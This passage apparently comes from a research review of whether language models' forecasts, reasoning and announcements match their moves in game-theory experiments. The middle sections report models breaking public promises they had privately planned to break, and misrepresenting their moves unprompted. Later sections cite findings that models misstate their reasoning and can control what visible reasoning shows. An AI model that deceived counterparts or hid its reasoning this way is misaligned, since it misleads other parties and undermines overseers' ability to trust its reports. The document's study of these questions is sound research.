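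Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a larger effect on the moves, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the prompt gave the opponent's move. This may be because a model given a definite move only has to compare two payoffs, while a model given a probability has to calculate expected values, and these models had to answer with a single letter.

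### A preference for one letter

Part of the gap came from the names of the options. When the best response was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent. When it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B before A didn't change this, so the bias was towards the letter A rather than the first option listed. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it.

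A model's preference for a particular letter can look like a strategy. If an experiment always labels cooperation A, a model that favours A will seem more cooperative than it is, and its play may seem to match a claim that it is forgiving. Switching the labels in half of the games avoids this problem. Fan and colleagues did so after noticing that GPT-3 preferred an option called U to one called V.

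### A smaller gap in newer models

The researchers also tested models whose hidden states they could not read, using verbal reports instead of probes. Acting on its own stated estimate would have earned GPT-5.4 mini more in only 8.5 percent of the games with two options, but in 28.1 percent of the games with three.

The gap is clearly smaller than in the three open models, but the drop from 95 percent to 8.5 percent may exaggerate the improvement. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one move has less room for the tiny gains that count towards these figures. The increase when a third option is added is better evidence that the gap depends on how hard the choice is, because it compares the same model using the same kind of estimate.

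GPT-5.4 mini still had a letter bias, but it favoured B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before choosing, mostly had no letter bias. Claude's reasoning often included an estimate of the opponent's strategy, which may have helped in the same way as putting the estimate in the prompt. The researchers measured lost payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, so these results don't show how large the gap is in models that reason first.

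### Extracting a conclusion from free text

When a model does write out its reasoning, a researcher has to decide which sentence is its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decisions in their reasoning with the actions they submitted. Wang found that the method used to identify the conclusion can greatly affect the result.

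One method searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the conclusion. The other used an explicit tag, a separate line on which the model had to write "DECISION" followed by its choice. The table shows how often the conclusion differed from the action. The figures in brackets are the share of responses in which each method could identify a conclusion.

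| Model | Mismatch with phrase search | Mismatch with explicit tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% (62%) |

Phrase searches often fail because models mention several options before deciding. If a model writes that raising is stronger but it could also call, the search may record a call. When the model then raises, the researcher wrongly counts a contradiction.

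The sample sizes implied by the confidence intervals suggest that Claude's tag result comes from a larger run with a different prompt, while both Gemini results appear to come from the same run. The Gemini comparison is therefore cleaner, and Gemini's mismatch rate still fell from 22.0 to 1.8 percent. Studies that infer a model's conclusion from its prose may seriously overstate how often the model contradicts itself.

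An explicit tag also makes the test easy, because the model writes its decision on one line and submits its action soon afterwards, so it has to do little more than repeat a word. The low mismatch rates show that models rarely fail at this last step, but the decision may still not follow from the reasoning above it.

### Restating a rule and then breaking it

To test the earlier step, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four labelled lines before each action, two of which gave numbers for equity and pot odds. Equity is the estimated probability that a hand will win. Pot odds are the number of chips needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call, so calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. A player who wins more often than that gains chips on average by calling.

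The other two lines gave a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is nearly twice the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Claude restated the rule correctly but decided to call, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" didn't justify raising.

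Claude then submitted a call, so comparing its decision with its action would not reveal that the decision conflicted with the rule two lines earlier.

Wang compared 1,928 of Claude's decisions with those the rule would give if the equity came from a computer simulation. Claude's decisions differed in 731 cases, and 653 of these had all four lines in readable form. They fell into three groups of similar size:

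- In 37.8 percent, Claude's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4 percent, its numbers were reasonable but its decision did not follow from the rule.
- In 28.8 percent, the hand was close to one of the rule's thresholds.

Claude therefore misapplied the rule in 218 cases, or about 11 percent of all decisions. In all but one, it was more cautious than the rule required, usually calling or checking (passing without a bet) when it should have raised. Random mistakes in comparing the numbers would have gone in both directions.

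Wang also tested a prompt that told Claude to apply the rule mechanically and to raise when the numbers required it, "even with a weak-looking hand". In a direct comparison, this prompt reduced misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions and increased agreement with the simulated rule from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. Since an instruction removed about half of the misapplications, most of the ones it removed were probably not arithmetic errors.

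The result is weaker evidence about Claude's own strategy than it may seem. Wang calls the rule the agent's own, but the prompt supplied it word for word and required Claude to repeat it. Claude may have been balancing an instruction against its own judgement of the hand. The rule is also aggressive. It requires a raise whenever equity exceeds the pot odds by a small margin, but many good players would only call with Claude's hand. A player with more conventional judgement would often be more cautious, which could explain why nearly all the errors went in one direction.

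Either way, writing a rule in the reasoning text did not determine the move. A researcher who predicted Claude's play from that rule would have expected too many raises. Giving the rule without asking for written reasoning didn't reliably help either. Claude's agreement with the simulated rule rose from 53.1 percent with a basic prompt to 54.6 percent with this one, while Gemini's fell from 55.9 to 49.3 percent.

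The pattern also varied between models. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1 percent of its readable decisions, and half of its errors came from poor estimates of equity. Wang could read only 62 percent of its responses, but the unreadable ones would have to be very different from the rest to close the gap with Claude.

### Frontier models that act on their beliefs

In some games, models follow their beliefs quite consistently. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models, including the reasoning models OpenAI o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1. They told each model how deeply its opponent would reason and checked whether the model chose the best response.

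In one of their games, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. If the opponent will ask for 20, the best request is 19, which earns 39. If the opponent has followed that reasoning and will ask for 19, the best request is 18, which earns 38. Each extra level of reasoning lowers the best request by one until it reaches 11. If the opponent will ask for 11, the best request is 20 again.

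Most of the models could find the best response even when the opponent reasoned several steps ahead, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. The models made more errors in a game that required them to multiply decimals. Widening the accepted margin from 5 to 10 percent of the correct answer often improved the results there, so many of these errors were small arithmetic mistakes.

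These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, because the tasks differed in several ways:

- Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli supplied the belief in this test, while the other models had to estimate the opponent's strategy from past moves.
- Their games lasted one round, so the models had no history to misread.
- Their models could reason at length, while Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss had to answer with a letter.
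- Their best-performing models had training in reasoning, which Llama 3.1 did not.

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the belief matters, because GPT-4's correct choices rose from 55 to 80 when the prompt supplied the opponent's move. The model matters too. GPT-5.4 mini had to estimate the opponent's strategy and answer without written reasoning, yet in games with two options it could rarely have gained much by choosing differently. No experiment has varied all four conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

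All these studies also leave out how a move affects the opponent's later play, which is central to repeated games. They define the best move as the one that earns the most against the opponent's next move or, in the bandit task, the one with the highest score. This works if the opponent won't react. But if a model in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with a tit-for-tat player, looking only at the next move would count this as a belief-action gap, even when the game is likely enough to continue that cooperating earns more overall. To tell whether a model's move follows from its beliefs in such a game, a researcher also has to consider how the model expects the other player to respond.

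## Promises and announcements made to other players

Other players can respond to an announcement, but not to a model's private forecast or reasoning. A model may therefore gain by announcing one move and making another, so a mismatch can be deliberate rather than a sign that the model misjudged its own behaviour.

Economists call promises and announcements cheap talk when they are not binding and sending them does not directly reduce the sender's payoff. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that cheap talk can influence the outcome even among perfectly rational players.

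### Plan, announcement and move

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six repeated games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent writes a private plan that covers its intended move, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents make public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
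3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its move.

Each agent then sees everyone's moves and payoffs and rates its trust in every other player from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the prompt for the next round's plan.

In 18 of the 126 conditions, all five agents were copies of one model, and the other 108 mixed two models. Each condition had 20 games of ten rounds, for a total of 1,000 decisions across the five agents.

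| Game | Rules with five players |
|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Going earns 10 if fewer than half go and loses 5 otherwise; staying home earns 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteering earns 0; not volunteering earns 1 if someone else volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 |
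| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens to a pool, which grows by half and goes to everyone in equal shares |
| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; earn three times the group's lowest effort minus twice one's own |

Commitment breaking means making a move that differs from one's announcement. The premeditation rate is the share of these breaks in which the announcement already differed from the private plan:

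premeditation rate = (decisions where move ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (decisions where move ≠ announcement)

Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in the Diner's Dilemma and announces the cheap meal every time.

| Planned meal | Announced meal | Ordered meal | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | 6 |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | 2 |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | 1 |
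| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | 11 |

The agent breaks its announcement in 8 of 20 decisions, or 40 percent. In 6 of those 8, it had already planned to order the expensive meal, so its premeditation rate is 75 percent.

In games with more than two options, the formula differs slightly from the paper's description of it. If an agent plans to catch 5 fish, announces 2 and catches 3, this is premeditated under the formula but not under the description, because the agent didn't follow its plan.

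### How often the models broke their announcements

The table gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself. The figures in brackets are premeditation rates, most of them calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
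| El Farol Bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 (76) | 0 | 25.0 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent, Claude from 0 to 61.9 percent, and Llama from about 10 to 98.6 percent.

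The incentives explain some of this range. In Weakest Link, an agent that expects everyone else to choose an effort of 5 earns the most by also choosing 5, so it has no reason to break a promise to choose 5. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in that game, and every agent earned the maximum of 5 points a round.

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive meal gives a diner 5 points more enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 points to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.2. Ordering it therefore gains the diner 3.8 points whatever the others order, so a promise to order the cheap meal is hard to believe. If all five order the expensive meal, each earns 2 points, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one.

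Across all 18 conditions, when models broke their announcements, their plans already differed from what they had announced 79 percent of the time. The figure was 65 percent for GPT-5.2, 74 percent for Claude and 93 percent for Llama.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 premeditated only 13 of its 292 breaks (4.5 percent) in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The rate was also below half for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma and Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons, although Shi and colleagues describe the first case as the exception. In all three games, the best move depends on what the others do, so an agent can have a good reason to change its mind after hearing them. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where one choice always earns the most, the rate was above 90 percent for every model.

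Some broken promises that count as unplanned may have followed the agent's plan. The prompt asked agents how they would react to the other announcements, but the formula uses only the intended move. Suppose an agent plans to volunteer unless another agent offers, announces that it will volunteer, then withdraws when another agent offers. It has followed its plan, but the researchers would classify its move as an impulsive deviation.

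The method can also misclassify a change of mind as an intention to deceive. In 18.4 percent of its decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 announced something other than its planned move and then did what it had announced. The researchers label these decisions "intended deceptive", but GPT-5.2 kept 93 percent of the announcements that departed from its plan in this game, so it had probably revised the plan after hearing earlier speakers.

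### Changes over ten rounds

Some models broke far fewer announcements as the game went on but did not always become more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in round one and only 6 percent in round two, and the rate stayed below 30 percent after that. Its average payoff was about 2 points throughout, so nearly every Claude agent must have ordered the expensive meal in every round, and the rate fell because the agents changed what they announced.

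In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's rate of false announcements fell from 97 to 5 percent and Claude's from 100 to 8 percent. By the end, Claude was mostly keeping promises to contribute, while GPT-5.2 was mostly announcing truthfully that it would contribute nothing. Their payoffs imply how much they contributed, because the average payoff in this game is 5 points plus half the average contribution. Claude's average contribution rose from zero to about 2.1 tokens. GPT-5.2's rose to 1 token in round two and then fell to almost nothing.

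Repetition did not always make models more honest. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it broke 10 percent of its announcements in round one and between 31 and 38 percent from round four on. The researchers think it learned to let others volunteer.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that hears several others promise to volunteer can gain a point by breaking its own promise, but only if one of the others keeps theirs. In round one, 60 percent of Claude agents and 98 percent of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and then did not. Nobody volunteered in any of these groups, so every agent lost 5 points.

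Messages can also make play more consistent without making it more honest. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models and found that exchanging messages before play mostly made their behaviour more consistent from round to round. The size of the effect varied by model and context, and in a few social or team settings messages made behaviour less consistent. But a model can consistently break its word, as GPT-5.2 did by ordering the expensive meal in every round of the Diner's Dilemma.

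### Broken announcements that help other players

Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their announcements about equally often in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 mostly announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and its agents earned 2.00 points a round. Llama mostly did the reverse, and its agents earned 2.99.

Although the Llama agents' announcements were false, their play was generous. Each agent gave up 3.8 points by not ordering the expensive meal, which saved the other four diners 1.2 points each, or 4.8 in total.

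It isn't clear why Llama announced the expensive meal. It had almost always planned to order the cheap one, so it wasn't changing its mind at the last moment. The false announcements hurt its reputation. Llama agents gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, although nearly all of them ordered the meal that helped the group. This is partly because the scale's highest rating is for players who reliably do what they announce.

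In El Farol, Llama's false announcements helped no player. Its agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, earning nothing. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 points each without lowering the others' scores. An observer who noticed the pattern could have predicted Llama's moves in both games by reversing its announcements.

All players are sometimes better off when one of them breaks an announcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion paper, gives an example in which three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. Two players announce a catch of 4 each, and the third announces 2. If all three catch what they announced, they take 10 fish and earn nothing. If the third player catches only 1, the lake survives and all three earn something.

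To tell whether a model is exploiting other players, a researcher needs to know both how often it breaks its promises and what each player would have earned if the model had kept them.

### When different models play together

Earnings differed greatly in groups that mixed models. The table shows average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent announced first and played with four agents that ran a different model.

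| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One GPT-5.2, four Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude do not. On this account, Llama orders the cheap meal after the others promise to do so, then pays a share of the expensive meals they order instead. The gaps appeared in round one and lasted for all ten rounds. A lone Llama did even worse when it announced after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 points among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

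The paper's own figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Within a group, anyone who orders the expensive meal earns exactly 5 points more than anyone who orders the cheap one, so the payoffs reveal how often each model ordered each meal. The results differ between the two kinds of group in which a lone Llama announced first:

- Among GPT-5.2 agents, Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 31 percent of rounds, and GPT-5.2 almost never did, although it announced the cheap meal about 79 percent of the time. Llama's orders matched GPT-5.2's announcements 52 percent of the time, the most that these shares allow. Llama therefore seems to have ordered the cheap meal only when GPT-5.2 had announced it, as the explanation predicts.
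- Among Claude agents, Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 52 percent of rounds. But Claude broke only 14 percent of its announcements, so it usually announced the expensive meal truthfully. About four fifths of Llama's cheap orders came after such an honest announcement.

Misplaced trust could therefore explain Llama's losses to GPT-5.2, but not most of its larger losses to Claude. It is also hard to reconcile with the results from all-Llama groups, where Llama ordered the cheap meal even after the others announced the expensive one. Llama may simply have tended to order the cheap meal, unlike GPT-5.2 and Claude.

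The pattern reversed in the Diner's Dilemma when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llamas earned 4.38 points each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The paper does not explain this. The results may be mislabelled, or adding a second Llama may have changed how both models played.

A player can also earn more than the others without exploiting them. The largest earnings gap in the experiment was in El Farol, where a lone Claude that announced last among four Llamas earned 8.51 points more than they did. The Llamas mostly stayed home, so Claude's visits to the bar did not reduce their earnings. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, anyone who orders the expensive meal makes the others pay for part of it.

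Claude and GPT-5.2 earned the same when they played together because both kept ordering the expensive meal. In some of these groups, both models announced the cheap meal at first but truthfully announced the expensive one by round four. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs never improved.

### Whether the models really planned to break their word

A model's private plan is also generated text, and it may not reflect how the model produces its announcement or move. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation.

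The prompts may also have encouraged mismatches. In the planning stage, the agent had to answer separate questions about which action it planned to take and then what it would say in public, which suggests that the two answers could differ. For the final move, the agent had to give its "ACTUAL action" and was told that the choice was private, which also suggests that the announcement was not a commitment.

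Both later prompts also included the agent's own plan, so a model that had written that it would announce the cheap meal and order the expensive one could follow that text at each stage. This makes the test easier than the one Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave Gemma 3, which never saw its declared strategy again. A high premeditation rate may partly reflect models following a plan in their prompt, much as they usually submit the action they have just written down.

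In *Effect of Private Deliberation*, Poje, Brcic and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with a private deliberation step used deception in repeated games and earned more over time than an agent without the step. They designed the agent to combine deliberation with deception, though, so the result doesn't show that private deliberation alone leads a model to break its promises.

The prompts can't fully explain the broken announcements. Given the same questions in both games, Claude broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma and none in Weakest Link. The wording may have made deception more likely, but the models still responded to each game's incentives.

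A control experiment could measure the effect of the planning questions' wording. Some agents would make announcements without writing a plan, some would plan only a move, and others would plan a move and an announcement separately. If the last group broke its announcements much more often than the others, that would suggest the planning questions were causing part of the gap.

### Promises in a single round

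Single-round experiments remove any concern for reputation. In one such experiment, reported in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), 18 models each chose a move, then wrote a message about it before the other player chose. Because the model had already chosen its move, a mismatch between message and move could not come from a change of mind. The prompt contained no instruction to deceive.

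The researchers compared matching pennies, where a player can gain by misleading the other, with a cooperative game and a game in which every payoff was zero. In another version, the other player had already moved, so the model's message about its own move could not affect the result. All 18 models misrepresented their move in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning also tended to misrepresent their moves more often.

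If a model breaks its promises more often when a false message would benefit it than when it would gain nothing, that is better evidence that it chooses some mismatches strategically than a high break rate in one game would be. Confusion and other errors should occur in both conditions, so the break rate when a false message gains nothing provides a baseline for them.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models on the same six games as the repeated experiment, with one round each. The researchers assigned the announcements by telling each model that it had "publicly announced" a particular action, and they tested every possible announcement. The models' moves differed from the assigned announcements in 56.6 percent of cases on average.

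With that design, even a model that ignores its assigned announcement will often seem to break a promise. Its move will differ from the announcement half of the time in games with two options and five sixths of the time in games with six. That averages 67 percent across the six games, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. The overall rate was lower, at 56.6 percent, so the assigned announcements seem to have made some models more likely to play the announced move. The effect was clearest for Qwen3-30B, which broke only 29.4 percent of its announcements.

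When announcements are assigned, players also can't use them to coordinate. In Weakest Link, GPT-5 departed from 83 percent of its assigned announcements, many of which differed from the effort levels the other players had announced. In the repeated version, GPT-5.2 chose its own announcements and broke 57 percent of them in the first round and 15.3 percent over the whole game. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that results for assigned promises may not apply to promises that models make themselves.

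The broken announcements also seemed deliberate in the repeated-game experiment but not in the single-round one. For the single-round games, the researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and about half of that reasoning did not mention the announcement. They conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflecting on the promise. In the repeated games, the models had usually written beforehand that they would not do what they announced.

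The prompts probably account for much of this difference. In the repeated games, the models had to plan an announcement, so their text was bound to discuss it. In the single-round games, they didn't choose the announcement and had to give only brief reasoning for their move, so they may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

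## What a model's statements show about how it would bargain

Suppose a model says that it rejects any offer below half, and a company wants to know whether the model would do so in an important negotiation. Predicting this from the model's statement takes several steps, each of which relies on an assumption.

| Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The statement predicts that the model rejects 40 out of 100 | The words cover this situation and mean what the researcher takes them to mean |
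| The model rejects 40 in a test | Its play matches its statement |
| It rejects similar offers in other games and from other opponents | The tendency does not depend on one prompt or one kind of game |
| It rejects them in an important negotiation | Higher stakes and the deployer's instructions do not change the tendency |
| The next version of the model does the same | Further training preserves the tendency |

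The gaps in forecasts, reasoning text and announcements are mostly mismatches between what a model says and how it plays in the same game. Even a perfect match would not test the assumptions about other games, higher stakes and later versions.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two models faced different mixes of opponents, but the gap remained when an opponent had just cooperated, with Claude cooperating 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 percent.

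When models divided a sum with one another, they demanded between 32 and 51 percent of it on average, however much they cooperated in other games. A model that accurately calls itself cooperative may therefore still bargain hard. Cooperation and bargaining may not be fully independent, though, since Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones.

An important negotiation may happen only once, which makes it more like the last round of a repeated game than the earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. If both models had said "I usually cooperate," the statement would have been fairly accurate for both through round nine but wrong for Gemini in round ten.

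The deployer's instructions can also change how a model bargains. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4 divide 100 dollars in an ultimatum game with counteroffers. The second player almost never got more than half. When the researchers told that player to be cunning and to insult its opponent, it came out ahead in 82 percent of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff stayed at about 49 dollars, because some negotiations now ended without a deal. If GPT-4 had described its bargaining without those instructions, the description would not have matched how it played with them.

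New versions can differ even more. In Affonso's games, which used the same design for all four models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini and rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaced one of these models with its successor would need to test the new model.

### Forecasts, explanations and policies

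The evidence a model's statement needs depends on whether it is used to forecast future moves, explain past ones, or set a policy that someone intends to enforce.

A model's forecast of how it would bargain only has to be accurate, whether the model has insight into itself or is drawing on what it learned about AI assistants in general.

A reason can fit a move without having caused it. Affonso prints a response in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates just after a defection, on the grounds that mutual cooperation benefits both players in the long run. Across the cooperation games, Claude cooperated after only 4.5 percent of its opponents' defections, so this response makes it look more forgiving than it was. The same reason would have applied to most of the defections it punished, so it can't fully explain why Claude forgave this one.

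Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that language models "may systematically misrepresent the reasoning underlying their behavior". The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models can, when asked, better control what their visible reasoning shows.

If something makes the moves follow a policy, the policy doesn't have to describe how the model would otherwise play. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitment devices, which remove the other options, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives, for example through a penalty. A program that makes every move is a hard commitment. The programs that Llama 3 and Qwen3 wrote would turn down 40 dollars, although both models usually accepted it when they chose directly. A rule in the prompt is weaker than either kind of device, because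 the model can still make any move and faces no penalty for breaking the rule.

Even a program shows how an agent will act only if the program's output controls the action. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the code decides which button the other presses, a problem Clifton calls a credibility gap.

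### How often a responder has to keep its word

A stated rule can protect a player even if the player breaks it most of the time. Suppose a responder says it rejects any offer below 50 out of 100, but accepts an offer of 40 with probability q. A proposer that wants as much money as possible can offer 50 and keep 50 for certain, or offer 40 and keep 60 with probability q. The lower offer earns the proposer more on average only if 60q is greater than 50, which requires q to be above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

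The threshold falls as the offer becomes less generous, because the proposer keeps more when the responder accepts.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance rate above which this beats an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 83% |
| 30 | 70 | 71% |
| 20 | 80 | 63% |
| 10 | 90 | 56% |

If the responder breaks its stated rule and accepts 80 percent of offers of 40, the proposer expects only 48 from offering 40 and does better by offering 50. If the acceptance rate rises to 90 percent, the proposer expects 54 from offering 40, so it makes that offer instead, and the responder's expected income falls from 50 to 36. The stated rule describes the responder's behaviour poorly in both cases, but the small change in that behaviour has a large effect on the outcome.

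This assumes that the proposer knows the acceptance rate. A proposer that instead believes the statement offers 50 every time, so the responder never faces a low offer and the record of play cannot show that it would have accepted one.

Published results often don't show which side of the threshold a model is on. LIRIS's median responses for Llama 3 and Qwen3 imply only that both accept 40 dollars more than half the time. In Guo's experiment with GPT-4, responders told to care about fairness accepted 82.2 percent of offers that averaged about 31 dollars. A proposer that keeps 69 dollars 82.2 percent of the time earns about 57 dollars on average, so unequal offers to these responders would have been profitable. This estimate is rough because it ignores any tendency to reject the lowest offers more often.

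Showing that a model's acceptance rate exceeds 5/6, by the usual 5 percent standard, takes at least 17 trials, even if the model accepts every time. A model with a rate of exactly 5/6 would accept 16 times in a row 5.4 percent of the time and 17 times in a row 4.5 percent of the time.

In a repeated game, rejecting an offer can pay even if the responder cares only about money. Suppose one rejection makes the proposer offer 50 instead of 40 from then on. The rejection costs the responder 40 now and gains it 10 in every later round, so it breaks even after four more rounds. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and rejection pays when δ is above 0.8. In a game of known length, the same responder would reject 40 early on and accept it near the end, so "I reject anything below half" would describe only its early play.

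### Threats that a model makes or resists

Clifton treats a fairness norm as equivalent to a player's threat to leave both sides with nothing unless the other accepts their terms. In a one-round game, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off and can't change what the target has already done, so a purely rational threatener wouldn't do it. But people do carry out such a threat when they reject unfair splits in the ultimatum game. Clifton suggests that AI systems might too, if training in environments with other agents gives them similar habits.

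A model can also state that it will resist threats. In one of Clifton's examples, a threatener can commit to carrying out a threat. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, it loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0.

Suppose the target says that it never gives in, but gives in with probability g. A threat earns the threatener 5g − 2(1 − g) on average, which is positive when g is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. So a target that breaks its word 30 percent of the time makes threats profitable. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the responder could accept offers of 40 in 80 percent of cases without making low offers profitable. How closely a model must follow its stated rule depends on what the other side gains and loses by testing it.

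A target that is only partly firm also loses the most. If it gives in 30 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 per threat. A target that always gives in loses 5. If the target never gives in and the threatener knows this, the target loses nothing, because the threatener would lose 2 by making a threat and gain nothing.

A model that doesn't carry out its threats does less damage when the other side refuses, but it also weakens its credibility. Clifton notes that agents in repeated interactions can earn credibility by making good on their claims. A model that carries out only about half of its threats, as GPT-5.2 may have done in the chat experiment, does the opposite. A counterpart that has learned to ignore the bluffs may then ignore a threat that the model does carry out.

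### Whether self-reports help to prevent conflict

Some proposals for preventing conflict between AI systems rely on the systems keeping their word. Clifton describes one in which two countries dispute a territory and agree to give it to the winner of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If the territory is worth 100 to each country, the first would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, then a war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second on average. The simulation is worth 60 and 40.

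After the simulation, the losing country gets nothing if it honours the result, but it could still expect 40 or 20 from a real war. The agreement works only if the loser keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, or has made a commitment it can't undo.

It would be useful to know in advance which systems keep promises and which tend to escalate. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes measuring traits that make catastrophic conflict more likely, such as spite, vengefulness and a willingness to take risks. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale.

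A sceptic could argue that self-reports add little to such measurements. The conflicts that matter most would involve future systems in situations that nobody has observed. Taylor concedes that researchers can't currently simulate these situations well enough to confirm that a measurement predicts behaviour in them, and may never be able to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiating tactics can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. Such an agent's description of how it handles a tough opponent would be no more reliable than its training.

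Agents may also have reasons to mislead. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that others can't observe an agent's strategy and that the agent has incentives to misrepresent it. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, instructing GPT-4 to fake desperation raised its payoff by about 20 percent. If a model expects its answers to reach a future counterpart, it has a reason to describe itself as tougher or needier than it is. The sceptic can add that self-reports take less effort to collect only because they skip the play that would show whether they are true, so researchers might as well measure the play.

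One reply is that researchers can measure the mismatch, at least in ordinary settings. Instead of observing a catastrophic conflict, Taylor proposes looking for measurements that predict behaviour across the situations researchers can check. Abels and colleagues offer some encouragement, since their estimates from one game usually predicted a model's choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. But this result supports the sceptic's recommendation to measure dispositions through play.

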